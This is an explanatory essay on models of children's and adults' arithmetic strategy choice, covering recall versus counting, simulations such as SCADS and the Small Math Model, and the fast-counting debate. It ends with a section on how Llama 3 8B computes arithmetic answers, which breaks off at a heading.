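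Children do adopt faulty procedures in other parts of arithmetic. Siegler gives the example of a boy who worked out 307 − 182 as 285. In the middle column, he took 0 from 8 instead of borrowing from the 3 to take 8 from 0. Such errors are common among American children but much rarer among Korean children, who better understand how borrowing preserves a number's value. Countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the view that understanding protects children from faulty methods only in the parts of arithmetic where they have that understanding. Children can misapply even a sound strategy. In the study with Stern, the children who had practised only problems like 18 + 5 − 5 were also more likely to use the shortcut on problems where it does not work.

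Understanding does not always come first, either. Siegler reports that in multi-digit addition and subtraction, a substantial share of children grasp the concepts before they master the procedure, and another substantial share master the procedure first. Teaching either one can improve both. When Rittle-Johnson and Alibali taught fifth graders to solve equations with a missing number, lessons on the concept greatly improved both understanding and procedure, while lessons on the procedure greatly improved procedure and improved understanding somewhat less. Young children can also benefit from a counting method they did not discover themselves. *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners* reports that children who did not count on their fingers got better at addition after adults taught them to.

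## How a child could choose between recall and counting

In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed an account of how a five-year-old could recall 2 + 1 but count out 4 + 5, and they built a computer simulation of it. In their account, the child always tries to remember the answer first, and she counts if she finds nothing in memory that she trusts. She never has to compare the two methods or judge how hard the sum is, which would be a lot to ask of a child who often can't explain how she added.

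### From memory search to counting

Siegler and Shrager assumed that a child's memory links each sum to several answers, some of them wrong, and that these links differ in strength. They called the set of strengths a distribution of associations. Siegler gives the example of 5 + 3, which a child might associate with 6, 7 and 9 as well as 8. A distribution is peaked if one answer has most of the strength and flat if several answers share it.

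The simulation goes through these steps for each sum:

1. It sets a confidence criterion, which is the strength an answer must exceed before the child will state it. It also sets a limit on the number of memory searches.
2. It draws an answer from memory. Answers with stronger links come up more often, so an answer with 80% of the total strength comes up on 80% of searches.
3. If the answer's strength exceeds the criterion, the child states it. Otherwise the simulation searches again, until it reaches the limit.
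4. If every search has failed, the child counts.
5. The link between the sum and the stated answer becomes stronger. This happens whether the child recalled the answer or counted it out, and whether it was right or wrong.

The program picks the criterion at random for each problem, so the same simulated child is stricter on some trials than on others. The criterion does not represent a conscious decision.

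### Working through 3 + 4

The strengths below are invented. They could belong to two children, or to one child before and after a year of practice. Each strength is a share of the total, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer to 3 + 4 | Flat distribution | Peaked distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 |

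Suppose the criterion is 0.25 and the child may search twice. With the flat distribution, only 7 exceeds the criterion. Her first search finds it with a probability of 0.30. The other 70% of the time she searches again, and again has a 0.30 chance of finding it. Her chance of recalling the answer is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51,

and she counts on the remaining 49% of trials. With the peaked distribution, her chance of recall is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, so she counts on only 4% of trials. In general, if the answers above the criterion have a combined share p of the strength, the chance of recall within n searches is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

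The criterion matters much more when the distribution is flat. If the criterion rises to 0.35, the child with the flat distribution never states a recalled answer, because even 7 falls below it. If it falls to 0.18, 6, 7 and 8 all exceed it, and she states a recalled answer on 91% of trials but is wrong more often than right, saying 7 on 39% of all trials and 6 or 8 on 52%. The child with the peaked distribution recalls 7 on 96% of trials under any of these criteria.

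A child may therefore count a lot because her memory is weak or because her criterion is strict. Siegler called children with good memories and strict criteria "perfectionists". *Cognitive Addition* (Geary and Wiley, 1991) describes how to distinguish the two explanations by error rate, since people with a strict criterion should make few mistakes when they do recall an answer.

The model also explains why a child might use different methods for the same sum on two occasions, as about a third of the children did in Siegler and Shrager's study. With a criterion of 0.25, she would change method on about half of all pairs of trials with the flat distribution (2 × 0.51 × 0.49) and about 8% with the peaked one. Apart from any effect of learning on the first trial, she is equally likely to change in either direction, which fits the many backward changes Siegler and Shrager observed.

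### Counting as practice for recall

Each time the child states an answer, she strengthens its link to the problem, so counting gradually changes what she can recall. Suppose a child with the flat distribution counts out 3 + 4 twenty times, and each stated answer adds 0.05 to the strength of its link. If she gets 7 eighteen times, 6 once and 8 once, the strength of 7 rises from 0.30 to 1.20, which is 60% of the new total of 2.00. With the same criterion and two searches, she now recalls 7 on 84% of trials. A careless counter who gets 7 ten times, 6 five times and 8 five times has only 40% of the total strength on 7, and recalls it on 64% of trials. Raising the criterion to 0.50 would prevent the careless counter from ever recalling 7, but wouldn't change the careful counter's rate.

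The better a child is at counting, the sooner she switches to recall. Siegler finds it somewhat ironic that backup strategies such as counting contribute to "their own demise". In the simulation, recall takes over because correct counts make the distribution more peaked, and no separate component triggers the switch.

Siegler reports that children who carry out backup strategies more accurately also recall correct answers more often, in addition, subtraction and identifying written words. The model predicts this, but children who are good at arithmetic might do both well for other reasons. Children's mistakes are more specific evidence. When children work out 8 × 4 by adding fours, they may add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or they may slip in the adding and get 33. Siegler found that these two types of error are also the most common when children recall products, and when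 adults answer under time pressure. Someone could confuse 28 or 36 with 32 without ever having miscounted, because they are its neighbours in the four times table, but this doesn't explain 33, which isn't in that table.

The simulations usually recover from early errors, even though they learn their own mistakes, because a child with a flat distribution keeps counting, and counting gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Siegler's multiplication simulation got eight of its first ten attempts at 8 × 9 wrong but recovered in this way.

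### Do children count when they need to?

In the model, a flat distribution makes a child more likely to make mistakes and more likely to count. Children should therefore use overt strategies, such as counting on their fingers, most often on the problems that produce the most errors. Siegler found a strong positive correlation between errors and overt strategy use in addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, 4- and 5-year-olds usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 but usually used an overt strategy on 4 + 3. In their chapter in Kail's volume, Siegler and Araya call such choices adaptive, meaning that children use the fastest and easiest strategy that is still likely to give the right answer.

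The correlation alone does not establish this. Young children often miscount, so some sums might have high error rates because children solve them by counting. When children choose freely, they also use the strategies on different sums, which makes it hard to tell how good each strategy is. This invented example shows how misleading their results can be. A child solves equal numbers of easy and hard sums, and the table gives the share she gets right.

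| Condition | Easy sums | Hard sums | All sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must recall every answer | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Must count every answer | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Free choice: recalls easy sums, counts hard ones | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The first two rows show that counting is at least as accurate as recall on every kind of sum. A researcher who saw only the free choices would find that recall was right 95% of the time and counting 80%, and might advise the child to stop counting, which would halve her accuracy on hard sums. The rows also show that by choosing between the two methods, she is as accurate as if she had counted every time, but answers half of the sums much faster.

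Siegler and Lemaire developed the choice/no-choice method to measure how fast and accurate each strategy is when people can't save it for the problems that suit it. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*. In one condition, people choose between two or three strategies. For each of those strategies, there is another condition in which they must use it on every problem. Researchers can then check whether people who are free to choose pick the strategy that works best for them on each problem.

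Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, first used the method in three experiments with 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds. The participants multiplied multi-digit numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. A strategy's speed and accuracy on a problem, relative to the alternatives, best predicted how often people chose it. Features of the problems also influenced the choice independently. Both age groups performed better when they could choose their strategy.

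These results are good evidence that people choose well between strategies, but only indirect evidence for the 1984 model, because the participants were adults and a calculator is not a backup for a failed memory search. The method has also given similar results with children and simple sums. In *Efficiency and Adaptiveness of Multiple School-Taught Strategies*, Torbeyns, Verschaffel and Ghesquière tested first graders with strong, moderate and weak mathematical abilities on sums such as 7 + 8. The children could go through ten (7 + 3 + 5) or start from a double (7 + 7 + 1), and they used both strategies efficiently and adaptively. Because both strategies are forms of decomposition, a model that offers only recall or counting cannot explain how the children chose between them.

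Caviola and colleagues note that this method's short list of permitted strategies may leave out the one a person would find best on a given problem. The method may also be hard to enforce, since a child told to recall every answer could still count silently. Caviola and colleagues' own experiments used free reports and a longer list of options. The third and fifth graders chose differently depending on how complex a subtraction was and whether the numbers stood side by side or one above the other. So a child's choice of strategy doesn't depend only on difficulty.

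### Choosing between several strategies

In the 1984 model, the child counts only after recall has failed. This explains when she counts, but not why she counts from one on some sums and from the larger number on others. By 1988 Siegler had a more general version that records how quickly and accurately each strategy has worked, on the particular sum and on all sums together. The simulation uses these records to give each strategy a strength, then chooses among counting from one, counting from the larger number (the min strategy) and recall with probabilities proportional to their strengths. If it chooses recall and finds no answer above the confidence criterion, it chooses a strategy again.

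Siegler uses these records to explain why children favour the min strategy more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. Like young children, the simulation makes more errors per count when it starts from a number above one. Suppose the risk of an error is 1% per count from one and 4% per count from a larger number. On 9 + 1, counting from one takes ten counts and succeeds 90% of the time, while the min strategy takes one count and succeeds 96% of the time. On 5 + 5, counting from one also succeeds 90% of the time, but the min strategy takes five counts and succeeds only 82% of the time. The simulation therefore comes to use the min strategy more than counting from one on 9 + 1, but for a while does the reverse on 5 + 5. Eventually recall replaces counting on both sums.

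A new strategy has no record, so the simulation might never try it. Siegler solved this by giving each new strategy extra "novelty points", which it gradually loses as the simulation uses it. He compared this to people's interest in using abilities they have just acquired.

In 1995, Siegler and Christopher Shipley published the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM), which developed these ideas. ASCM also applies what it learns about a strategy on one problem to similar problems. Siegler and Araya report that it became faster and more accurate, used advanced strategies more often, chose sensibly on unfamiliar problems and reproduced differences between individual children. Its designers already knew most of these facts about children when they built it, so the match shows only that such a mechanism could produce children's choices. The experiments with adults were a stronger test because they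 checked predictions that Siegler and Lemaire had derived from ASCM.

Geary and Wiley describe a 1988 revision of Siegler's 1984 model in which a sum such as 6 + 9 activates possible answers and the counting procedure at the same time, and the child uses whichever is more active. In another proposal, recall and calculation run in parallel, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. All these models predict more counting when memory is weak, so the correlation between errors and counting fits all of them. They differ in what happens on a single trial. In the 1984 model, a child who counts has always tried to recall the answer first, whereas in the 1988 revision she may start counting straight away.

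### How SCADS finds a new strategy

ASCM can learn when to use the min strategy but cannot discover it. In 1998 Shrager and Siegler added the ability to discover strategies in a model called SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation). SCADS starts with recall and counting-all, like the preschoolers Siegler and Jenkins observed. It learns to choose between strategies as ASCM does, but has three further parts.

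SCADS has a component called the attentional spotlight. Each strategy is a series of small operations, and carrying out those that SCADS has not practised enough takes attention. As the operations become more familiar, they take less, which leaves more for finding new strategies. This would explain why children discover strategies on easy sums and after correct answers, since that is when they have attention to spare.

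SCADS uses the freed attention to examine a record of what it did on a sum and look for improvements. It has two rules for this. One deletes an operation that repeats work done elsewhere. The other creates a version of a strategy that always uses the numbers in a particular order, if the strategy has been faster or more accurate with that order.

A simplified run with 3 + 5 shows how the rules lead to the min strategy. SCADS begins with counting-all, in which the last count repeats the first two, so it cuts the repetition and counts straight through from 1 to 8. While using this method, it learns that starting with the larger number works better and that it can get the right answer by counting each object only once. It can then delete the count from 1 to 5 and go straight to "5, 6, 7, 8".

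The same rules could also produce bad strategies, for instance by deleting the second number. The third part of SCADS, a filter that implements the goal sketch, rejects these strategies before they are used.

SCADS discovered the min strategy in all 30 of its runs, each time after discovering the continuous count. *SCADS* lists eight ways in which the model's behaviour resembles that of children, including slow generalization of new strategies and wider use of them after challenging problems. The fact that SCADS never carried out an illegitimate strategy is less informative than the others, because its designers had built in a filter that prevented it. The slow spread of the min strategy is more interesting, because SCADS has no rule that limits the use of new strategies. The min strategy spread slowly because it had to build up a record of success, while counting-all already had a long one.

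### Discovery without the filter

Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, object that SCADS leaves the most important thing unexplained, namely how a child who has not yet mastered addition could know enough about it to judge whether a new strategy is legitimate. They also point out that SCADS changes strategies much faster than children do.

Their alternative learns by trial and error without a filter, but strongly favours actions that a child would already have practised. Counting-all consists entirely of such actions. After counting to "3" in 3 + 5, the child may carry on to "4" out of habit. If she recognises the right answer when she reaches it and stops there, she has used the continuous count without noticing any redundancy. Later, she recalls where the count to the first number ends instead of counting up to it. Hansen and colleagues use the 1984 memory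 mechanism for this step, so a child in their model can recall part of a procedure as well as the answer to a whole sum.

This model reproduced the gradual change in strategies, but Hansen and colleagues tested it only on the ten sums with totals up to 5. They could compare it with children only in broad terms because the detailed data were unavailable. The model still raises a problem for treating a strategy as a fixed unit. Hansen and colleagues suggest that children may often assemble what psychologists call a strategy from smaller pieces while solving the problem. If so, a child's methods would share parts, although each complete procedure would still produce an answer by itself.

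In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica also use no filter. Their learner prefers procedures that are simple, fast and accurate. With only these preferences, it started by counting on from the first number and went directly to the min strategy, skipping the two methods that children use earlier. When the researchers first had it imitate a teacher who used counting-all, it went through counting-all, the continuous count, counting on from the first number, and then the min strategy. Teaching may explain why children start with such a slow method. But the learner's third step does not fit the preschool study, in which no child counted on from the first number before finding the min strategy.

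All of these models can produce much of what children do, so a good match with the order of children's strategies does not show whether children have a goal sketch. The models differ in how they explain where strategies come from. Both SCADS and the model by Hansen and colleagues keep the 1984 account of recall, in which a child says a remembered answer only if it is strongly enough associated with the problem.

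### The Small Math Model

Rahman and Shrager have rebuilt the 1984 theory, which Shrager co-authored, in a small neural network called the Small Math Model. The network works with the numbers 1 to 5 and two operations, addition and counting up. It represents each number as a vector of adjustable values, called an embedding, as language models do with tokens. A gate then adjusts how much weight each number gets, depending on the operation. When counting from 3 to 4, for example, the network learns to emphasise the 4, because the 4 determines which number comes next. For 3 + 4, it learns to emphasise both numbers.

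The network gives every possible answer a probability, which takes the place of the strengths in the 1984 model. It then measures its confidence by the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. If the invented strengths for 3 + 4 were probabilities, the flat distribution would have an entropy of about 2.4 bits and the peaked one about 1.0. High entropy means low confidence. The 1984 criterion looks only at the strength of the answer that memory has produced, whereas entropy depends on how all the answers compare.

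When its confidence is too low, the model counts on simulated fingers, using an ability to count up that it also has to learn. If it is not confident about the next number in a count, it receives the correct one, as a child might from a parent. It then trains on the answer it counted out, so that it can recall that answer more easily next time. In the 1984 model, by contrast, the designers set the initial associations to reflect children's experience of counting.

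Rahman and Shrager trained the model for 50,000 cycles, with easier problems more common at first. Accuracy on addition stayed level for a while and then rose quickly as the model used finger-counting more. After another short plateau, accuracy rose gradually until it was nearly perfect. Finger-counting peaked during the first rise, had several smaller peaks later, and then declined to zero. If the researchers introduced addition too early, the model did poorly at first because it could not yet count well enough for finger-counting to help, but it soon improved with more training.

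The answers to 3 + 4 changed in a similar way. Early in training, the model was biased towards 3 and 4, the numbers in the problem, and 5, the next number in the count. Errors in finger-counting also made 6, 8 and 9 more likely. By the end of training, the model gave 7 a probability of almost 1. The rise and fall of finger-counting resembles one of Siegler's overlapping waves, but the strategy dies out more completely in the model than in children, many of whom still solve some sums by counting on in seventh grade.

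Rahman and Shrager built finger-counting and recall into the model, along with a rule for switching to finger-counting when confidence in recall is low. Training then determined how well each method worked and when the model switched. The repetition that counting requires also comes from outside the network, because the surrounding program feeds the network's outputs back in as inputs. The experiment therefore shows that embeddings and gating are compatible with Siegler and Shrager's theory, but not that a large language model, which learns to predict text and has no finger-counting routine, develops separate strategies or a rule for switching between them.

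Rahman and Shrager compare a child's distribution of associations with the probabilities that a language model gives to possible answers. For 3 + 4, both may favour 7 while leaving some chance of 6 or 8. But the probabilities alone do not show how the language model arrived at them. In the 1984 model, 6 has some strength because the child has answered 6 before. In a language model, 6 could get its probability from many neurons that each favour a range of numbers, even if "3 + 4 = 6" never appeared in the training data. A spread of probabilities also does not make a language model switch to another method unless some mechanism responds to that spread. Written working could serve as a backup strategy in Siegler's sense, but only if the language model used it when its immediate answer was unreliable.

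## Adults: recall, fast counting and quick checks on an answer

The Small Math Model eventually stops finger-counting and relies entirely on recall, but adults say they still use several methods. In 1996, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz had 16 adults solve the 100 sums of two single-digit numbers and report how they solved each one. According to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013), the adults reported recall on more than 80% of sums up to 10 but on only 47% of larger ones, excluding doubles such as 7 + 7.

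Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, found a wider gap between small and large sums. Their 90 students in Geneva reported recall for 80% of the small sums and 24% of the large ones. When the students worked out a large sum, they mostly used decomposition, usually through ten, as in 9 + 3 = 9 + 1 + 2. They were fastest when the two numbers were far apart. In such sums the larger number is close to ten, and the smaller one is easy to split.

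The mix of strategies varies between groups of adults. In a 2001 study by Campbell and Xue, which HealthDay reported, Canadian students fell back on methods such as counting and grouping, while students from China relied more on memory. White Canadians took 1.1 seconds on average to solve simple problems, compared with 0.9 seconds for both Chinese-Canadians and students from China. Geary and Wiley compared 60 young and 60 elderly adults and found that the elderly group had the more mature mix of strategies, although the young group was faster overall. The difference in strategies may reflect how schools taught arithmetic to each generation rather than a change during adulthood.

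*Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* reports that some adults, like Siegler's "perfectionists", recalled answers much less often when they could choose their method than when they had no choice. Familiarity with the numbers also affects the choice. In a doctoral thesis, Metcalfe (2010) had people practise sums such as 3 + 4 and 6 + 9, then tested them on new combinations of the same numbers, such as 4 + 6. Participants reported recall more often for these new sums, although they had not practised the answers.

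### Twenty milliseconds per count

Researchers disagree about how adults solve the smallest sums, although nearly everyone says they recall the answers. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that children took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, while adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer. Since nobody could count fifty numbers a second, they concluded that adults recall the answers but go back to counting in about 5% of trials. This would produce the adults' average increase, because 5% of 410 milliseconds is about 20.

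Barrouillet and Thevenot tested a different explanation, that adults do count to solve these sums but too fast to notice. They gave 91 students the 16 sums of numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Except on doubles, response times rose in a nearly straight line, by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total. The students took 95 milliseconds longer on 2 + 4 than on 2 + 1. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubted that more practice with 2 + 1 could explain this. Both sums are very common, and people recognise a word that occurs 3,000 times per million words only about 15 milliseconds faster than one that occurs 60 times.

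Barrouillet and Thevenot had not asked the students about their methods, so some might have counted deliberately. In the study by Uittenhove and colleagues, students solved all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9 six times, then solved each one again a week later and said how they had done it. The researchers selected 51 students who reported recall on practically every sum up to 10, and analysed only the sums each student claimed to have recalled.

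| Sums up to 10 | Example | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, not doubles | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Doubles | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 plus a number from 5 to 9 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| All others | 6 + 3 | −5 ms (no reliable effect) |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Groen and Parkman's explanation. If occasional slow counting caused the slope, the slope should also appear on sums like 6 + 3, where there is more to count. The steep slope on the smallest sums depended on working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a few seconds. Students in the lowest third of working-memory scores took 70 milliseconds more per unit, compared with 29 for those in the highest third. Working memory made no significant difference to the slope on the other kinds of sum.

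Uittenhove and colleagues propose that someone solving 3 + 2 in their head represents the 3 as three separate items and steps through the number sequence once for each ("1, 2, 3"), then does the same for the 2 ("4, 5"). Each step takes about 45 milliseconds. People can attend to only about four items at once, so the procedure fails if either number is larger than 4. It resembles preschoolers' continuous count from one, rather than the min strategy, because its length depends on both numbers.

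One weakness of the study is that the times and the reports came from different sessions. A student could have counted out 4 + 3 deliberately in the first session and recalled it a week later. But to produce this pattern, students would have had to switch from counting to recall mainly on the smallest sums, where they had the least reason to count.

### The case for recall

In a 2018 review, Chen and Campbell defended the view that adults recall small sums. They attributed the slope in answer times to interference, meaning that a remembered answer takes longer to find when other memories compete with it. They also argued that there is no real break at 4. They wrote that times for sums with a 1 rise steadily up to a total of 8, and that times for the larger sums look flat only because sums to 10 are unusually easy. Sums to 9 might benefit from being close to 10.

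Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, replied that solution times for the larger sums without a 1 stay flat even with the sums to 10 excluded, with a slope of 1 millisecond. Interference should slow these sums too. They also argued that if sums to 9 benefit from being next to 10, sums to 11 should too, yet the students in Geneva were much slower on those. This argument is weak, because adults solve many sums above 10 by decomposition, which takes longer however easy the neighbouring sums are.

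*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) tested 128 people aged 8 and over, including 40 adults. It left out doubles and sums to 10, but kept sums with a 1. When the adults answered aloud, their response times rose by 59 milliseconds per unit if both numbers were 4 or less, and by 67 milliseconds if one was larger. The break at 4 had disappeared, as Chen and Campbell would expect.

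Part of the 67 milliseconds may come from averaging easy and hard sums together. Adding 1 is quick, and sums with a 1 make up a smaller share of the problems as the total grows. The table shows how large this effect could be if every sum with a 1 took 0.82 seconds and every other sum took 0.92, which are close to the averages for the 51 students in Geneva.

| Total | Sums with a 1 | Other sums with a number above 4 | Average time |
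|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.820 seconds |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.870 seconds |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.887 seconds |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 0.895 seconds |

Mixing easy and hard sums makes the average time rise by about 24 milliseconds per unit, even though the total has no effect on the time for either kind. This is roughly a third of the slope in the study. Interference could explain the rest, but so could slow counting on some trials, which the fast-counting account allows for larger numbers. The mixing also inflates the slope for the smallest numbers, so these times do not settle the dispute.

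Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they added silently. In 8- and 9-year-olds, many of whom still count, activity in three regions increased with the total. One was the left intraparietal sulcus, which is important for processing numbers. The researchers reasoned that this increase should disappear in older people if they recall the answers instead. In people over 10, it remained for sums of numbers up to 4 but was not reliable for sums that included a larger number.

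This fits fast counting, but the evidence is modest. Among adults, the difference between the two kinds of sum barely reached statistical significance, and in only one of the three regions. Activity in a brain region also does not show which procedure the region is carrying out. The researchers suggest that the effect might be absent for larger numbers because people solve those sums in more varied ways.

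In *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, Campbell and Chen tested whether adults do simple addition by fast counting. In "alphabet arithmetic", people work out B + 3 by counting "C, D, E". Practising this also makes them faster at B + 2, because the longer count includes the shorter one. In three experiments with 108 people, practising sums such as 4 + 3 did not make them faster at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1. This is evidence against fast counting, unless adults have already practised counting so much that they can't get any faster. In that case, though, practising 4 + 3 should make people faster at that sum only if they start to recall its answer.

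*Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* describes the debate about addition as unresolved. It also summarises *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition* (Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues, 2016), which looked for a slower version of the fast procedure in children. The children's times fitted a change from slow to fast counting better than a change to recall. Baroody argues in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that the evidence for recall is not clear-cut, though he is not neutral, since he proposed fast automatic procedures himself in 1983.

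The dispute is only about sums like 3 + 2. Uittenhove and colleagues accept that adults probably recall doubles and sums such as 6 + 3, and suggest that adults solve 7 + 1 with a rule, saying the next number after 7. Whichever side is right about 3 + 2, adults report using a mixture of strategies on larger sums.

### What "I just knew it" can establish

An adult who says she just knew that 3 + 2 is 5 is probably right that she didn't count deliberately. Across all 81 sums, the 51 students took an average of 0.91 seconds when they reported recall and 1.41 seconds when they reported working out the answer. But fast counting would feel the same as recall if she noticed only the result, so we can't tell from her report or her speed which one she used.

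Fast counting can be mistaken for recall. This does little to undermine children's reports of slow counting, which agree with their solution times. It is a bigger problem for studies that treat every quick answer as recall, because they could record a change from counting to recall when a child had only become faster at counting. In language models too, an answer that seems to arrive all at once can come from a series of steps.

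Fast counting would also change the account of how people choose between methods. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that adults may reverse the order in Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model, trying fast counting first and turning to memory when a number is too large to count quickly. Alternatively, adults may start both at once and use the answer from whichever finishes first.

### Quick checks on a stated answer

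People can use other shortcuts when they only have to judge whether a given answer is right. Psychologists call this task verification, and finding the answer oneself production. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* reports that people usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. A product is even whenever one of its factors is, so 23 has the wrong parity (it is odd when it should be even). On size alone, 23 should be harder to reject than 22, because it is closer to the correct answer, 24.

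Any whole-number multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, so 5 × 7 cannot be 36. Similarly, 225 ÷ 15 cannot be 345, because dividing a positive number by 15 makes it smaller. The second example comes from *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast*, a study in which people judged 80 equations as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers took faster rejection of equations that broke a principle like this one as a sign that a person knew the principle. They chose the wrong answers so that differences in distance from the correct answers would not explain the faster rejection.

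Faster rejection does not prove that people apply a parity rule, though. Of the 81 products of two numbers from 1 to 9, 56 are even, so people may reject odd answers faster because they look less like products. Problems with two odd factors could separate the explanations. For 7 × 3, which is 21, people who check parity should reject 22 faster than 23, while people who rely on familiarity should reject 23 faster. Addition offers another test, because 41 of the 81 sums are even and 40 are odd, so even and odd answers should be about equally familiar.

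People seem to recall products even when they could use a quick check instead or don't need the answer. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* reports that people find it harder to reject a wrong product if it is close to the correct one and is a multiple of one of the factors, such as 28 for 8 × 4. In another experiment, in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*, people saw two digits, such as 3 and 7, then a two-digit number, such as 18. They only had to say whether either digit appeared in the number, but they were slower when the number was close to the digits' product. People may therefore use quick checks alongside recall rather than in place of it.

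### Answers that break two rules

A wrong answer can break the parity rule and the five rule at the same time. This makes it useful for testing whether people combine the checks or use only one. The correct answer to 5 × 27 is 135, which is odd and ends in 5. An experimenter could show people these four wrong answers:

| Stated answer | Breaks the parity rule | Breaks the five rule | Distance from 135 |
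|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | No | No | 10 |
| 150 | Yes | No | 15 |
| 147 | No | Yes | 12 |
| 146 | Yes | Yes | 11 |

If people use only one check on each problem, always the faster one, they should reject 146 no faster than an answer that breaks only the rule that check tests. If they run both checks at once and either can trigger a rejection, they should reject 146 faster on average. For example, if each check takes 0.8 seconds half the time and 1.2 seconds the other half, independently of the other, people will take 1.0 second on average to reject an answer that breaks one rule. When an answer breaks both rules, at least one check finishes in 0.8 seconds on three-quarters of trials, so the average falls to 0.9 seconds.

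In this example, the first check to finish decides alone, so a faster average isn't enough to show that people combine evidence from several checks. But if people sometimes rejected 146 in 0.7 seconds, such a race could not explain it, because neither check ever finishes that soon. Evidence from both checks would have to build up together towards a decision, which would be a closer parallel to a bag of heuristics.

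### Rejecting an answer and producing one

A person can reject an answer that breaks even one rule, but an answer that passes the checks may still be wrong. For example, 16 has the correct parity for 8 + 6 and is about the right size. To confirm that the answer is 14, a person needs another method, such as recalling the sum or working it out.

When adults judge whether an equation is true or false, a quick check can be enough to reject a wrong answer. If they have to produce the answer themselves, the same check gives only a property of it, such as whether it is even. The neurons in Llama 3 8B that favour numbers of a certain parity or range also give only a property of the answer.

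People may also use memory differently when they produce an answer and when they verify one. Campbell and Tarling (1996), in *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification*, concluded that people verify products partly by how familiar the whole equation seems, without first recalling the answer. Earlier research had often assumed that people recall the correct answer and compare it with the one given. Campbell and Tarling studied how multiplication errors carried over from one problem to another. When people produced a wrong answer, it matched an answer from an earlier production problem about twice as often as expected by chance. Earlier verification problems had no strong effect of this kind on production. They did influence errors in verification, but earlier production problems did not.

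In principle, a person could combine several checks to find an answer. The answer to 5 × 7 must be odd, end in 0 or 5, and lie between 30 and 40, which leaves only 35. People can use each check to reject wrong answers, but this does not show that they ever look for a number that passes all three. This method would also fail on many simple sums. For 8 + 6, knowing that the answer is an even number from 12 to 16 still leaves 12, 14 and 16.

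## Llama 3 8B: many heuristic neurons acting on one sum

People can reject a wrong arithmetic answer because it is odd when it should be even, or because it is far too large. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models produce most of their arithmetic answers by combining clues of this kind. In their account, many neurons each favour a different set of numbers, and the model answers with the number that receives the most total support. They studied four models, focusing mainly on Llama 3 8B, released in 2024.

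### Problems with one-token answers

Each problem had the form "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it can give any answer in that range in one forward pass. The researchers left out problems whose answers were negative or too large for one token. For division, they used only the whole-number part of the result, so the answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. They put no solved examples in the prompt, because they might then have mistaken components that process examples for part of the arithmetic. None of the models had extra training on arithmetic.

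| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, two older models, got most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. They look better at division mainly because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

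### Finding the circuit

To find the components that matter, the researchers used activation patching on 100 problems for each operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. For 226 − 68, they might patch in one component's output from a run on 21 + 17. Let r be the right answer (158) and r′ the answer to the other problem (38). If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, the component's effect is

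E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The researchers averaged each component's effect over all the problems.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect. One in layer 16 copies the first number to the "=" position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving information into the positions these three heads copy from, the circuit worked as well as before. Each of the three therefore passes on information about only one token, and the model combines the two numbers only at the "=" position.

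The first MLP has already added detail to each number by then. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal vectors. The probes succeeded only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 onward. For addition and subtraction, the circuit contains only MLPs after that layer, so the MLPs must produce the answer.

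### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means

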